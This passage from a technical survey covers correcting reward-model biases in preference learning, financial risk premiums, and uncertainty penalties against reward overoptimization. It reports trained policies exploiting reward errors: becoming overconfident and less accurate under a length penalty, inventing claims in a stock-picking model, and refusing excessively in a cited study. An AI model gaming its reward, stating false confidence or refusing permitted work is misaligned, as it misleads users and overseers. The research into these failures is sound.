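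The remedy is to subtract each prompt's average score and average length before fitting. In the example, the slope is then 0.1 per 100 words, and removing it gives the two responses to each prompt the same score.

On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, however, subtracting the fitted curve left all five reward models with a positive correlation between length and score within prompts, and for the four newer models it was stronger than before. Presumably harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores, so the curve would slope downwards and subtracting it would add a reward for length. The accuracy of solutions selected using AllenAI-Llama-8B's scores fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

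The probe did better overall. It moved every within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval towards zero, and responses picked with it won more than half of the comparisons for four of the five reward models. On GSM8K it raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 32.8% to 36.4% and changed the other models' accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The probe suits this test because it is built from long and short answers to the same question.

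The exception is AllenAI-Llama-8B. The probe reduced the model's correlation with length almost to zero, but the judge preferred the new picks only 46.2% of the time. This may be because some of its preference for shorter responses was justified.

### Bias substitution

A correction can also fail by causing unintended changes to other features. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when removing one feature from the reward shifts optimisation to another feature correlated with it.

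The covariance formula for weak training shows how this happens. Compared with training on r̂ alone, training on r̂ − λL changes the average of any feature z by approximately a further

−λ · Cov(L, z)/β.

A length penalty affects every feature that varies with length among the reference policy's responses. Hedging, for example, takes extra words, so the penalty discourages it even though the developer only wanted shorter answers.

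Sycophancy can be linked to length as well. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum. The forum's users had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the language model and the post, so a length penalty would tend to favour them. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, sycophancy was not reliably linked to length.

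#### A length penalty in training

To observe substitution directly, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus λ points per 100 tokens, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. For each value of λ, they did four 600-step runs with different random seeds.

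They then tested the policies on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. Each policy gave an answer and a probability that the answer was correct. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, graded the answers. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
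| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but TriviaQA accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 while stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU accuracy would have called the penalty a success.

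Stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. None of this happened without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone was not responsible. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty removed hedging, which the reward model already scored lower. That fits the controlled edits, in which Skywork-Llama-8B usually scored a hedged correct answer in mathematics below a confident wrong one. But the experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of the 0.19 increase in the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Stating answers more firmly doesn't in itself make them wrong, so something else must have changed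 too. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure whether the policy refused more questions, though they consider that an unlikely explanation.

The results also vary a good deal between runs. For λ = 8, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52. For λ = 4, the shifts in confidence and accuracy are at or near the limit of what four runs can detect.

The penalty was very strong. If Skywork's scores are in log-odds, as the standard training method implies, a penalty of 8 points for 100 tokens turns an even choice between two responses into odds of about 3,000 to 1. The same reward model had given padded solutions lower scores in the mathematics test, so for some prompts the penalty may have worsened an existing bias against length. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do serious damage that common checks miss. It is weaker evidence about penalties set using trusted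 labels, because Lamparth and colleagues tested none between 0 and 4.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao et al., 2025) provides some support from another group. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao and colleagues used a fixed length penalty with three other language models and a different reward model. The policies still got worse late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal, which the penalty does not address. However, Miao and colleagues showed this with examples and did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

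### What a fixed test set cannot show

Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by whether the trained policy's true reward rose or fell and whether its average on any other irrelevant feature changed.

| True reward | Other features unchanged | Another feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

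Their first theorem is that no score computed from a test on a fixed audit distribution can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the test.

The proof constructs four situations that have identical audit results but different outcomes after training. It uses three features, called length, confidence and quality here for illustration. The true reward is quality, the learned reward is the sum of all three features, and the correction removes length. In the audit distribution, the features are independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation 1. The audit uses the same responses, rewards and correction in all four situations, so every audit score is the same.

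Only the reference policy differs. In its responses, length may be correlated with confidence or with quality. Since the features are normal and the rewards are linear, the covariance formula holds exactly, and removing length changes the average of each other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. With β = 1, the four situations are:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Outcome |
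|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The 0.1 stands for any small positive number. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if longer responses from the reference policy tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The audit responses contain no information about which is the case.

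In the rows where another feature changes, confidence falls, although the learned reward overrates it. Most people would welcome that side effect, but under the definition a change in either direction counts. The theorem would hold even if only unwelcome changes counted, because reversing the sign of the correlation between length and confidence makes confidence rise by the same amount.

A more important limit is that the theorem requires the audit responses to come from a different distribution than the reference policy's. If the auditor samples from the reference policy and knows β, weighting each response by exp(r̂/β) estimates what the policy will do after training with the original reward, and weighting by exp(r̂′/β) does the same for the corrected reward. Lamparth and colleagues note this, and add that the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours responses that the reference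 policy rarely produces, which is when an audit matters most. The theorem also proves only that fixed tests can fail in this way, not how often they do.

Tests that look only at rankings also miss changes in the spread of the scores, which removing a feature causes. Suppose the learned reward is 0.5 × length + confidence + quality, and length has a correlation of −0.6 with confidence and −0.4 with quality. Removing length raises the standard deviation of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, because length had partly cancelled the other two. For training, this is similar to cutting the KL penalty coefficient β by about a fifth.

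By the second theorem, an auditor can always identify the outcome if they also have responses from the policies trained with the original and corrected rewards, know the true rewards of those responses, and track every other irrelevant feature. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by changes in averages between the two policies, and the auditor can compute those averages from the responses. In practice, the theorem is useful mainly as a list of what to measure.

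### The survey and the checklist

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to establish a clean success. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although for the fitted curve and the probe, Lamparth and colleagues found this in their own re-test. Another twelve measured an improvement in the policy's responses but did not report changes across a stated list of other features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

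The 30 corrections may still have succeeded. The twelve with measured improvements may well have been worth using, since a contaminated success still raises the true reward. But the survey shows that readers can't tell whether those improvements came with a new bias.

The checklist for anyone who proposes a correction has four main items:

1. Use the corrected reward for best-of-N or a short training run, and report the change in true reward.
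2. Measure other features of the resulting responses, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report the spread of the scores before and after the correction.
4. Test with at least two reference policies of different origins, and remove differences between prompts before estimating the effect of a feature.

When a correction lowers the true reward, Lamparth and colleagues also recommend trying only a fraction of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality, which rescaling the correction cannot recover. They also advise fitting the correction to a second set of audit data, for example one labeled by humans instead of a language model, because the outcome can depend on which data is used.

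Their training experiment doesn't fully meet this standard. It used one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single language model graded the TriviaQA answers used to measure accuracy and calibration. The re-test of the curve and the probe did not track other features, so it cannot show whether the failures were overcorrection or substitution.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification has limits. It compares averages, so it misses a policy that becomes overconfident on half of its answers and underconfident on the rest. It also treats each feature as either relevant or irrelevant to quality, although length is partly both. Finally, a developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy and finds no large shift can rule one out for those three features, but the policy may have changed in some way that nobody measured.

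## Risk adjustment where the reward is money

A predictable difference between a learned reward and the true reward is an error, but a market price can differ predictably from the average payoff without anyone being mistaken, because traders care about when they receive money as well as how much.

Take a contract that pays 1 dollar if there is a recession next year and nothing otherwise. Everyone agrees that the chance is 10%, so the expected payoff is 10 cents. But many people lose income in a recession, so suppose that a dollar is then worth 1.5 times as much to traders as in ordinary times. Weighting each outcome by its probability and by the value of a dollar gives 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 for a recession and 0.9 × 1 = 0.90 for no recession. With no interest, this contract and its opposite together must cost 1 dollar, because one of them is certain to pay. The price of the recession contract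 is therefore

0.15/(0.15 + 0.90) = 0.15/1.05 ≈ 0.143.

Buyers pay 14.3 cents for an expected payout of 10 cents, so they lose 30% on average. People who insure a house also lose money on average. Sellers earn an average of 4.3 cents, a risk premium that compensates them for agreeing to lose money at the worst time. An auditor who treated the price as a forecast would conclude that traders overestimate the chance of a recession by 4.3 percentage points, even though their beliefs are exactly right.

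Cochrane (2017) gives the general rule:

E[excess return] = −Cov(M, excess return),

where the excess return is the return above that of a safe asset and M is the value of a dollar in each outcome, here scaled to average 1. The recession contract returns +600% or −100%, M is 1.43 or 0.95, and both sides of the equation equal −30%.

Competition between traders removes some gaps between price and expected payoff, but not a gap caused by a risk that nearly everyone shares. *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets*, a blog post, contrasts a bet on England winning a football tournament with an investment in shares. England supporters might pay extra for a contract that pays if England loses, but plenty of other traders don't care who wins, and competition among them will bring the price down. With shares, the risk is a bad economy. Hardly anybody needs money less in a bad economy, so few people will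 sell protection against one for only its expected payoff.

### Alpha and the joint hypothesis problem

To test for bias after allowing for risk, economists regress an asset's excess returns on those of one or more risk factors:

excess return of asset = α + b · (excess return of factor) + u.

The slope b measures the asset's exposure to the factor, and the intercept α, called alpha, is the average return that this exposure does not explain. If the price is right and the factors capture the risks that matter, alpha is zero. *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2018) shows an early version with the stock market's return as the only factor.

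Suppose a share index falls 24% in a recession and rises 4% otherwise, for an average gain of 1.2%. The recession contract's slope on this index is (600 − (−100))/(−24 − 4) = −25. Exposure to the index therefore accounts for an average return of −25 × 1.2% = −30%, which is the contract's whole loss, so alpha is zero. If the contract cost 20 cents instead, it would lose 50% on average, and the index would account for about 21 percentage points of that loss. The remaining alpha of −29% would indicate that the contract was too expensive.

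But that conclusion depends on the choice of factor. A researcher who used a factor unrelated to recessions would get a slope of zero and an alpha of −30% even at the fair price. Eugene Fama calls this the joint hypothesis problem. He explains in *My Life in Finance* that economists can test whether prices reflect the available information only together with a model of how much return each risk should earn. A nonzero alpha may mean that the price is wrong or that the model of risk is wrong. Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency* gives the example of the capital asset pricing model, in which exposure to the market is the only risk that earns a return. The evidence contradicts the combination of this model and efficient markets, but it cannot show which of the two is false.

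Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing bets with a negligible risk premium. Econlib's *Eugene Fama* describes a test that uses football betting at half-time, when play stops but trading continues, so no news from the pitch can justify a price change.

Augenblick and Lazarus (2023), in *A New Test of Excess Movement in Asset Prices*, instead allow for an unknown risk premium by extending the test that compares movement in beliefs with the fall in uncertainty. Suppose a contract's price swings repeatedly between 90 and 10 cents. If a dollar is always worth nine times as much when the contract pays, the underlying probability swings between 50% and about 1%, which should still be rare for a rational trader. The prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, routinely moved more than the test's limits allow. Either traders' beliefs moved too much, or the relative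 value of a dollar in different outcomes changed a great deal over short periods. In further regressions, Augenblick and Lazarus found that the excess movement was associated with signs of overreaction, but found no link with changes in the price of risk, which favours the explanation that beliefs moved too much.

These tests are workable partly because researchers can observe the payoffs, so nobody has to judge what the recession contract was worth. The payoffs are also in the same unit, so researchers can subtract one return from another without finding a common scale.

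Another is that researchers can estimate the price of risk from many assets and compare the results. Given a 10% chance of recession, the index's two possible returns imply that a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a recession as otherwise. Finally, traders can profit by correcting pricing errors. If the recession contract sold for 20 cents, a trader could sell it and use 14.3 cents of the proceeds, plus a bet against the index, to reproduce its payoff. The trader would keep 5.7 cents whether or not a recession came, and such trades would push the price down.

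Even then, alpha can take a long time to measure. If the part of a fund's return that the factors don't explain has a standard deviation of 10% a year, 25 years of data give an estimate of alpha with a standard error of about 2 percentage points a year.

### Earnings forecasts from a prediction market

Bets on company earnings settle within days, and their risk premium should be small. In *Financial Prediction Markets*, Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025) used these bets to compare traders with professional analysts. On the prediction market Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if a company's earnings per share exceed the average analyst forecast at the time the contract opens. The sample has 299 contracts from 15 September to 15 November 2025, with an average trading volume of about $23,000.

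Companies beat the analysts' forecast 74% of the time, which suggests that the forecasts were too low. The usual explanation is that analysts want to please company managers, who like to announce that they beat expectations. The average contract price one day before the announcement was about 0.70, so traders had largely allowed for the low forecasts.

The traders' prices passed most tests for bias. Outcomes exceeded prices by 3 cents on average, with a t-statistic of 1.48, so the gap could be due to chance. Regressing outcomes on prices gave a slope of 0.89, not significantly different from 1. However, recent price changes predicted errors. If a price had risen by 10 cents over the last few days, the contract paid about 4.5 cents less, relative to its price, than one whose price had not moved (t = −1.96). This suggests that traders overreacted to news, although irregular pricing in a thinly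 traded market could produce the same pattern.

The 3-cent gap, if real, is almost certainly not a risk premium. Paying 70 cents for an expected 73 cents earns 4.3% in about eight days, or roughly 580% a year. Investors would not need nearly that much compensation, because they can spread the risk of one company's earnings across many companies. The test therefore largely avoids the joint hypothesis problem.

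The study also reports that the market was more accurate than analysts. The outcome favored by market prices one day ahead occurred 77% of the time, while analysts' late revisions were in the right direction 62% of the time. But always predicting that the company would beat the forecast would have been right about 74% of the time, and the market's accuracy seven days ahead was only 68%.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues also converted the prices into earnings forecasts. These were about as precise as the analysts' forecasts but less biased, since actual earnings exceeded 46% of them and 75% of the analysts'. The conversion used the distribution of surprises in the same sample, which traders could not have known in advance. The contracts also came from a single earnings season, when good economic news could have pushed many errors in the same direction. The evidence that analysts' forecasts were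 too low is therefore stronger than the evidence that the market was unbiased.

Other prediction markets do show biases. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, found that prices for sports contracts on Kalshi matched observed frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but not near its end. Parlays, which pay only if several bets all win, cost more than the product of the separate prices, and the gap grew with the number of bets. A football result doesn't change the value of a dollar for most traders, but some may enjoy risk. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) lists risk preferences among the explanations economists have proposed for the overpricing of long shots, along with misjudged probabilities, unequal information and market mechanisms.

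### Training on resolved questions

Developers can avoid risk premiums by rewarding a model for predicting outcomes and leaving prices out of the reward. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. The model read earlier news headlines and gave a probability q. Its reward was −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is

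−(q − p)² − p(1 − p),

which is highest when q = p. The second term is noise, which no forecast can reduce.

The reward has no systematic bias, but a single outcome can favour a bad forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecast of 70% gets −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.21. A forecast of 100% gets 0 if it happens and −1 if it doesn't, for an average of −0.30. The overconfident forecast is worse on average but gets the higher reward 70% of the time.

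The training algorithm can turn this noise into a bias. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the group contains only these two forecasts, the better-scoring one always gets +1 and the other −1. The 100% forecast scores better 70% of the time, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and training favours overconfidence. Without the division, the 100% forecast averages −0.045, and training favours the honest forecast.

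The experiments fit this explanation. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were in the top or bottom tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% when Turtel and colleagues removed the division. But some answers from the modified version switched between English and Chinese or contained gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for such text.

They tested the models on 1,265 later questions. Their best system, an ensemble of seven runs that also used about 100,000 generated training questions, had a Brier score of 0.190. The model scored 0.215 before training, and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices were much more accurate, at 0.151.

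Even so, simulated bets against those prices cost $433 in total and made a profit of $52, almost all of it on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that traders have missed. If the bets were independent, chance would typically move the total by about $14, so luck would be unlikely to explain the whole profit. But many questions probably concerned the same events, and the simulation assumed that every bet could go through at the last quoted price plus one cent.

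The model also could not choose which news it read. *FutureWorld* (2026) points out that this kind of training does not teach a model to search for information, and proposes training agents that do their own research on live questions.

### Training on trading returns

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to choose Chinese shares from daily news summaries. The reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus trading costs and the return of a market index. Training used data from July 2024 to June 2025. The test covered the next four months in China and in the United States, a market the model had not trained on.

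A second version, DSR, also rewarded sound reasoning. A language-model judge gave each answer a score s from 0 to 1 for consistency between the evidence, the reasoning and the chosen shares. DSR multiplied gains by 0.5 + s and losses by 2 − s.

| Portfolio | Return, China | Sharpe ratio, China | Return, US | Sharpe ratio, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | 3.31 | 10.4% | 2.42 |
| Model before training | 32.6% | 2.79 | 16.9% | 2.18 |
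| Trained on returns only | 37.6% | 3.03 | 12.6% | 1.71 |
| Trained with DSR | 37.8% | 3.04 | 15.3% | 1.95 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. Training on returns raised profits in China but lowered them in the United States. The rate of invented claims on the Chinese data rose from 1.9% to 22.5%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model had memorised shares that did well during training. DSR nearly eliminated invented claims on the Chinese data, but its average US return was still below the untrained model's. The US results varied considerably between runs, so the differences there are uncertain.

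The returns were real, but the training year contained only about 24 separate ten-day windows. Using 15 different investment styles for each day gave the model more examples but no new market history. A share that happened to do well that year could therefore earn a high reward repeatedly.

Subtracting the index return does not fully adjust for risk either, because it treats every portfolio as having a slope of 1 on the market. If the index rises 4%, a portfolio with a slope of 1.5 gains about 2 points of reward from its market exposure alone. In a rising market, training can therefore favour risky shares. GRPO removes only what is common to all portfolios sampled for the same prompt, so differences in their exposure remain. *Trading-R1* (2025) also subtracts the market return in its reward.

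DSR creates another incentive to take risks. Suppose a trade is equally likely to gain or lose 10%, and the judge gives the reasoning behind it a perfect score. The gain counts as 15 points and the loss as 10, so the average reward is +2.5 points for a trade with no expected profit, and this reward doubles if the size of the gamble doubles.

### What the Sharpe ratio corrects

A reward based on raw returns favours large bets whenever the expected return is positive. The Sharpe ratio removes this incentive, because doubling a position doubles both its average excess return and its standard deviation. In China, the trained portfolios earned about twice as much as the index but had slightly lower Sharpe ratios, so their higher returns came with proportionally more volatility. But the comparison is noisy because it covers only four months. If these ratios are annualised, as their size suggests,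 each has a standard error of about 1.7.

A positive Sharpe ratio also doesn't demonstrate skill. Selling the recession contract at its fair price earns 4.3 cents on average with a standard deviation of 30 cents, for a Sharpe ratio of 0.14, although its alpha is zero. Over a short period, the measured ratio can be far higher. If each year independently has a 10% chance of recession, 59% of five-year periods contain none. In those periods, a seller would earn the same 14.3 cents every year, with no measured volatility. A policy trained on such a period would learn to sell as much recession insurance as it could.

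*A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) also uses the Sortino ratio, which counts only downside volatility. This ratio has the same weakness, because data from a period without a recession don't include the losses a recession would cause.

Choosing among strategies after seeing their results inflates the Sharpe ratio further. In the discussion below *Risk Premiums vs Prediction Markets*, a commenter cites Bitcoin's ratio of 1.6 over five years as evidence against a ceiling of about 0.5. The post's author replies that the best performer always has a very high ratio in hindsight, and that the relevant ratio is the one an investor could have expected beforehand. Among 100 independent strategies with a true ratio of zero, the highest measured ratio over five years would average about 1.1. The same selection effect makes the winner of best-of-N look better than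 it is.

A simulator can also make consistent errors. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends that researchers keep training and test data in chronological order and state their assumptions about commissions, delays and the effect of trades on prices. If the simulator undercharges each trade by 0.1% of its value, it overstates the return of a policy that trades its full capital 200 times by about 20 percentage points.

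## Uncertainty penalties on non-financial rewards, and where they fail

An investor usually pays less for a risky payoff than for a certain one with the same average. An uncertainty penalty similarly lowers a learned reward where the reward model's estimate is judged uncertain, so that the policy gains less from high scores that may be mistakes. An ordinary reward model gives a single number with no sign of how reliable it is, so developers first have to estimate the uncertainty.

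### Estimating how unsure a reward model is

The usual method is to train several reward models, often five, on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The average of their scores for a response, μ, is used as the reward, and the standard deviation, σ, as the uncertainty. The models should give similar scores when the training data determine the score well, but chance differences in training can make their scores differ when the data do not.

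*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) notes that such ensembles take extra memory and computation. Some ensembles use less of both by sharing one language model and varying only the output layer or a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), an earlier comparison found that adapter ensembles were better than output-layer ensembles at preventing policies from exploiting reward errors.

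The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can undermine an ensemble. Two models may agree on every comparison even though one scores all responses to a prompt 3 points lower. Taking the lowest score would then always mean using that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a small penalty to the training loss for pairs whose two scores do not sum to zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, describes this step as crucial and often overlooked.

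A Bayesian final layer needs only one model. Let z be the list of numbers from which the last layer computes the score, with z⁺ for the chosen response in a training pair and z⁻ for the rejected one. The version in *RewardUQ* sums over all training pairs to get

H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + τI,

where I is the identity matrix and τ is a small positive constant. The uncertainty of a new response is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). With a single feature and τ = 1, 99 pairs that each differ by 1 in that feature give H = 100, so a response with z = 1 has an uncertainty of 0.1. With only three such pairs, the uncertainty is 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on how much the training pairs varied in a feature. It does not depend on whether the labels were right, because reversing every label just swaps z⁺ and z⁻, which leaves H unchanged.

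Other reward models output a distribution directly. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces PURM, which gives each response's reward a mean and a standard deviation. PURM predicts the chance that one response beats another by averaging the Bradley-Terry probability over both distributions. Training narrows the distributions for pairs the model ranks correctly and widens them for pairs it gets wrong, so inconsistent labels lead to wide distributions.

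PURM's penalty uses the average overlap between a response's distribution and those of other responses, rather than the standard deviation itself, on the grounds that a wide distribution matters only if it could be confused with others. A response with an exceptionally high mean therefore counts as fairly certain, even if that mean is wrong, because its distribution overlaps little with the others. For example, if all distributions have a standard deviation of 1, two with the same mean have an overlap of 1, while two whose means are 4 points apart have an overlap of only 0.14.

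### From uncertainty to a lower score

Developers use these estimates in three main ways:

- The lower confidence bound is μ − k·σ, where k sets the degree of caution.
- The worst-member rule takes the lowest score in the ensemble.
- The variance penalty is μ − λσ², where λ is the penalty weight.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) apply the lower bound to best-of-N, keeping the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest score. They prove that the expected shortfall from the ideal choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, and that raters' choices follow the true reward apart from random noise and differences in reliability. A consistent bias among raters towards a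 certain layout would violate the second assumption, and collecting more comparisons would not remove that bias.

#### One formula for several rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a single formula that connects the average, the worst member and the variance penalty. Let p be the distribution of rewards that the reward model considers possible for a response. Now imagine an adversary who replaces p with a less favourable distribution Q but pays a cost for moving away from p. The cautious reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

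minimum over Q of E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p).

To solve this, define Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, where Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β · log Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q. It is never negative, and it is zero when Q = Q*. The minimum is therefore

r̃ = −β · log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

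If p is a normal distribution, E_p[exp(−r/β)] equals exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, the adversary can change less and r̃ approaches the plain average. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the lowest score in the ensemble.

The normal version can be badly wrong when the scores are not normally distributed. Suppose four models score a response at 2 and the fifth scores it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives −1.84, slightly above the lowest score, while the normal version gives −11.6, far below any of the five scores. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge this excess pessimism at small β but still recommend the normal version as a default, because a handful of models is too few to show the shape of the distribution in detail. With five models, even the variance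 estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty on the policy, which they describe as a simplification. The two values could differ, since the KL penalty's β limits how far the policy moves, while the adversary's reflects distrust of the reward.

The formula also leaves open whether uncertainty should lower the reward. A second derivation by Hahami and colleagues, which averages over possible rewards instead of assuming an adversary, gives +β · log E_p[exp(r/β)]. For a normal distribution this is μ + σ²/(2β), which adds a bonus for uncertainty. They choose the penalty to stop the policy from exploiting errors. If p were exactly right and developers cared only about the average true reward, they would use μ. A penalty makes sense if developers especially want to avoid bad responses or do not trust p.

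#### The investor's version

The penalty formula also describes how a certain kind of investor values a gamble. Suppose an amount of money w has utility −exp(−a·w), where a larger a means a stronger dislike of risk. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount w* that the investor would accept in place of the gamble. It solves

−exp(−a·w*) = E[−exp(−a·w)], so w* = −(1/a) · log E[exp(−a·w)].

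With a = 1/β and the reward in place of money, this formula becomes r̃. A policy trained on r̃ with β = 0.5 therefore values uncertain rewards exactly as an investor with a risk aversion of 2 values uncertain sums of money. Hahami and colleagues call their formula the entropic risk measure, and the comparison with an investor is an inference from the algebra.

But such an investor is valuing one gamble in isolation. In a market, a risk premium compensates for risks that investors cannot spread across many assets, so an asset's own variance does not determine its premium. A policy answers many prompts, so errors that are independent across prompts mostly cancel in its average quality, while a shared error, such as a general preference for lists, does not. Yet the penalty grows with how much the ensemble members' errors differ, so it is small where they all make the same error. Penalising independent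 errors is still useful, because selection favours responses whose rewards happen to be overestimated.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β = 0.5, so the penalty is σ². Response A has a high but uncertain score. Response B has a lower score that varies little across the ensemble. Response C has a true reward of 1.5, but every ensemble member scores it about 1 too high, with little variation between them. Under the reference policy, A and B each have a probability of 49.5%, and C has 1%.

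| Response | μ | σ | After penalty | Share, trained on μ | Share, trained with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 70.3% | 27.3% |
| B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.41 | 25.9% | 61.9% |
| C | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.49 | 3.9% | 10.8% |

The penalty reverses the order of A and B, as intended. But C keeps a reward of 2.49, because the penalty measures disagreement and the members agree about C. After training, C's share is nearly three times as high with the penalty as without it, because the penalty removed most of the competition C faced from A.

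The other rules do no better. The lowest of five normally distributed scores with this mean and standard deviation averages about 2.38, so using the lowest score still overestimates C's value by almost 0.9. A lower confidence bound would have to be ten standard deviations below the mean to reach C's true value.

### Evidence that penalties help

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a remedy for overoptimization in language models. The researchers followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of the true reward, but trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on the larger model's labels for about 46,000 prompts. In half of the experiments, they reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

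In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy (the paper's abstract gives 70%). The true score never declined under the worst-member rule or the variance penalty, but it did under the plain average when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the worst-member rule and the variance penalty also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

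With noisy labels, disagreement within the ensemble rose to about 2.5 times its initial level when the policy trained on the average reward, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. The penalty evidently kept the policy to responses on which the reward models agreed. Agreement was a good guide to quality in this experiment, but the design favoured the penalty because randomly reversed labels do not push the reward in a consistent direction, whereas human raters may share a preference for flattery or length. Coste and colleagues note that the worst-member rule prevents overoptimization as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

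The PURM study trained reward models based on Llama-3.1-8B on four public preference datasets, then used them to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's responses with GPT-4o's.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Single standard reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble, average | 47.0% | 896 |
| Ensemble, worst member | 50.3% | 896 |
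| Ensemble, variance penalty | 47.8% | 896 |
| PURM with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

All the alternatives to the single reward model delayed the peak, but two of the three ensemble rules had a lower peak than the single model. PURM did best, but Sun and colleagues compared three weights for their own penalty and used only one, 0.5, for the ensemble's variance penalty. The highest point on a noisy curve also tends to overstate performance, and the language-model judge may share biases with the reward. The result supports PURM over the standard model in this setting, but it does not show whether distributions are generally better than ensembles.

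### Evidence on shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues designed their study to separate two sources of variety among reward models, the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on every task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations and writing factual news summaries.

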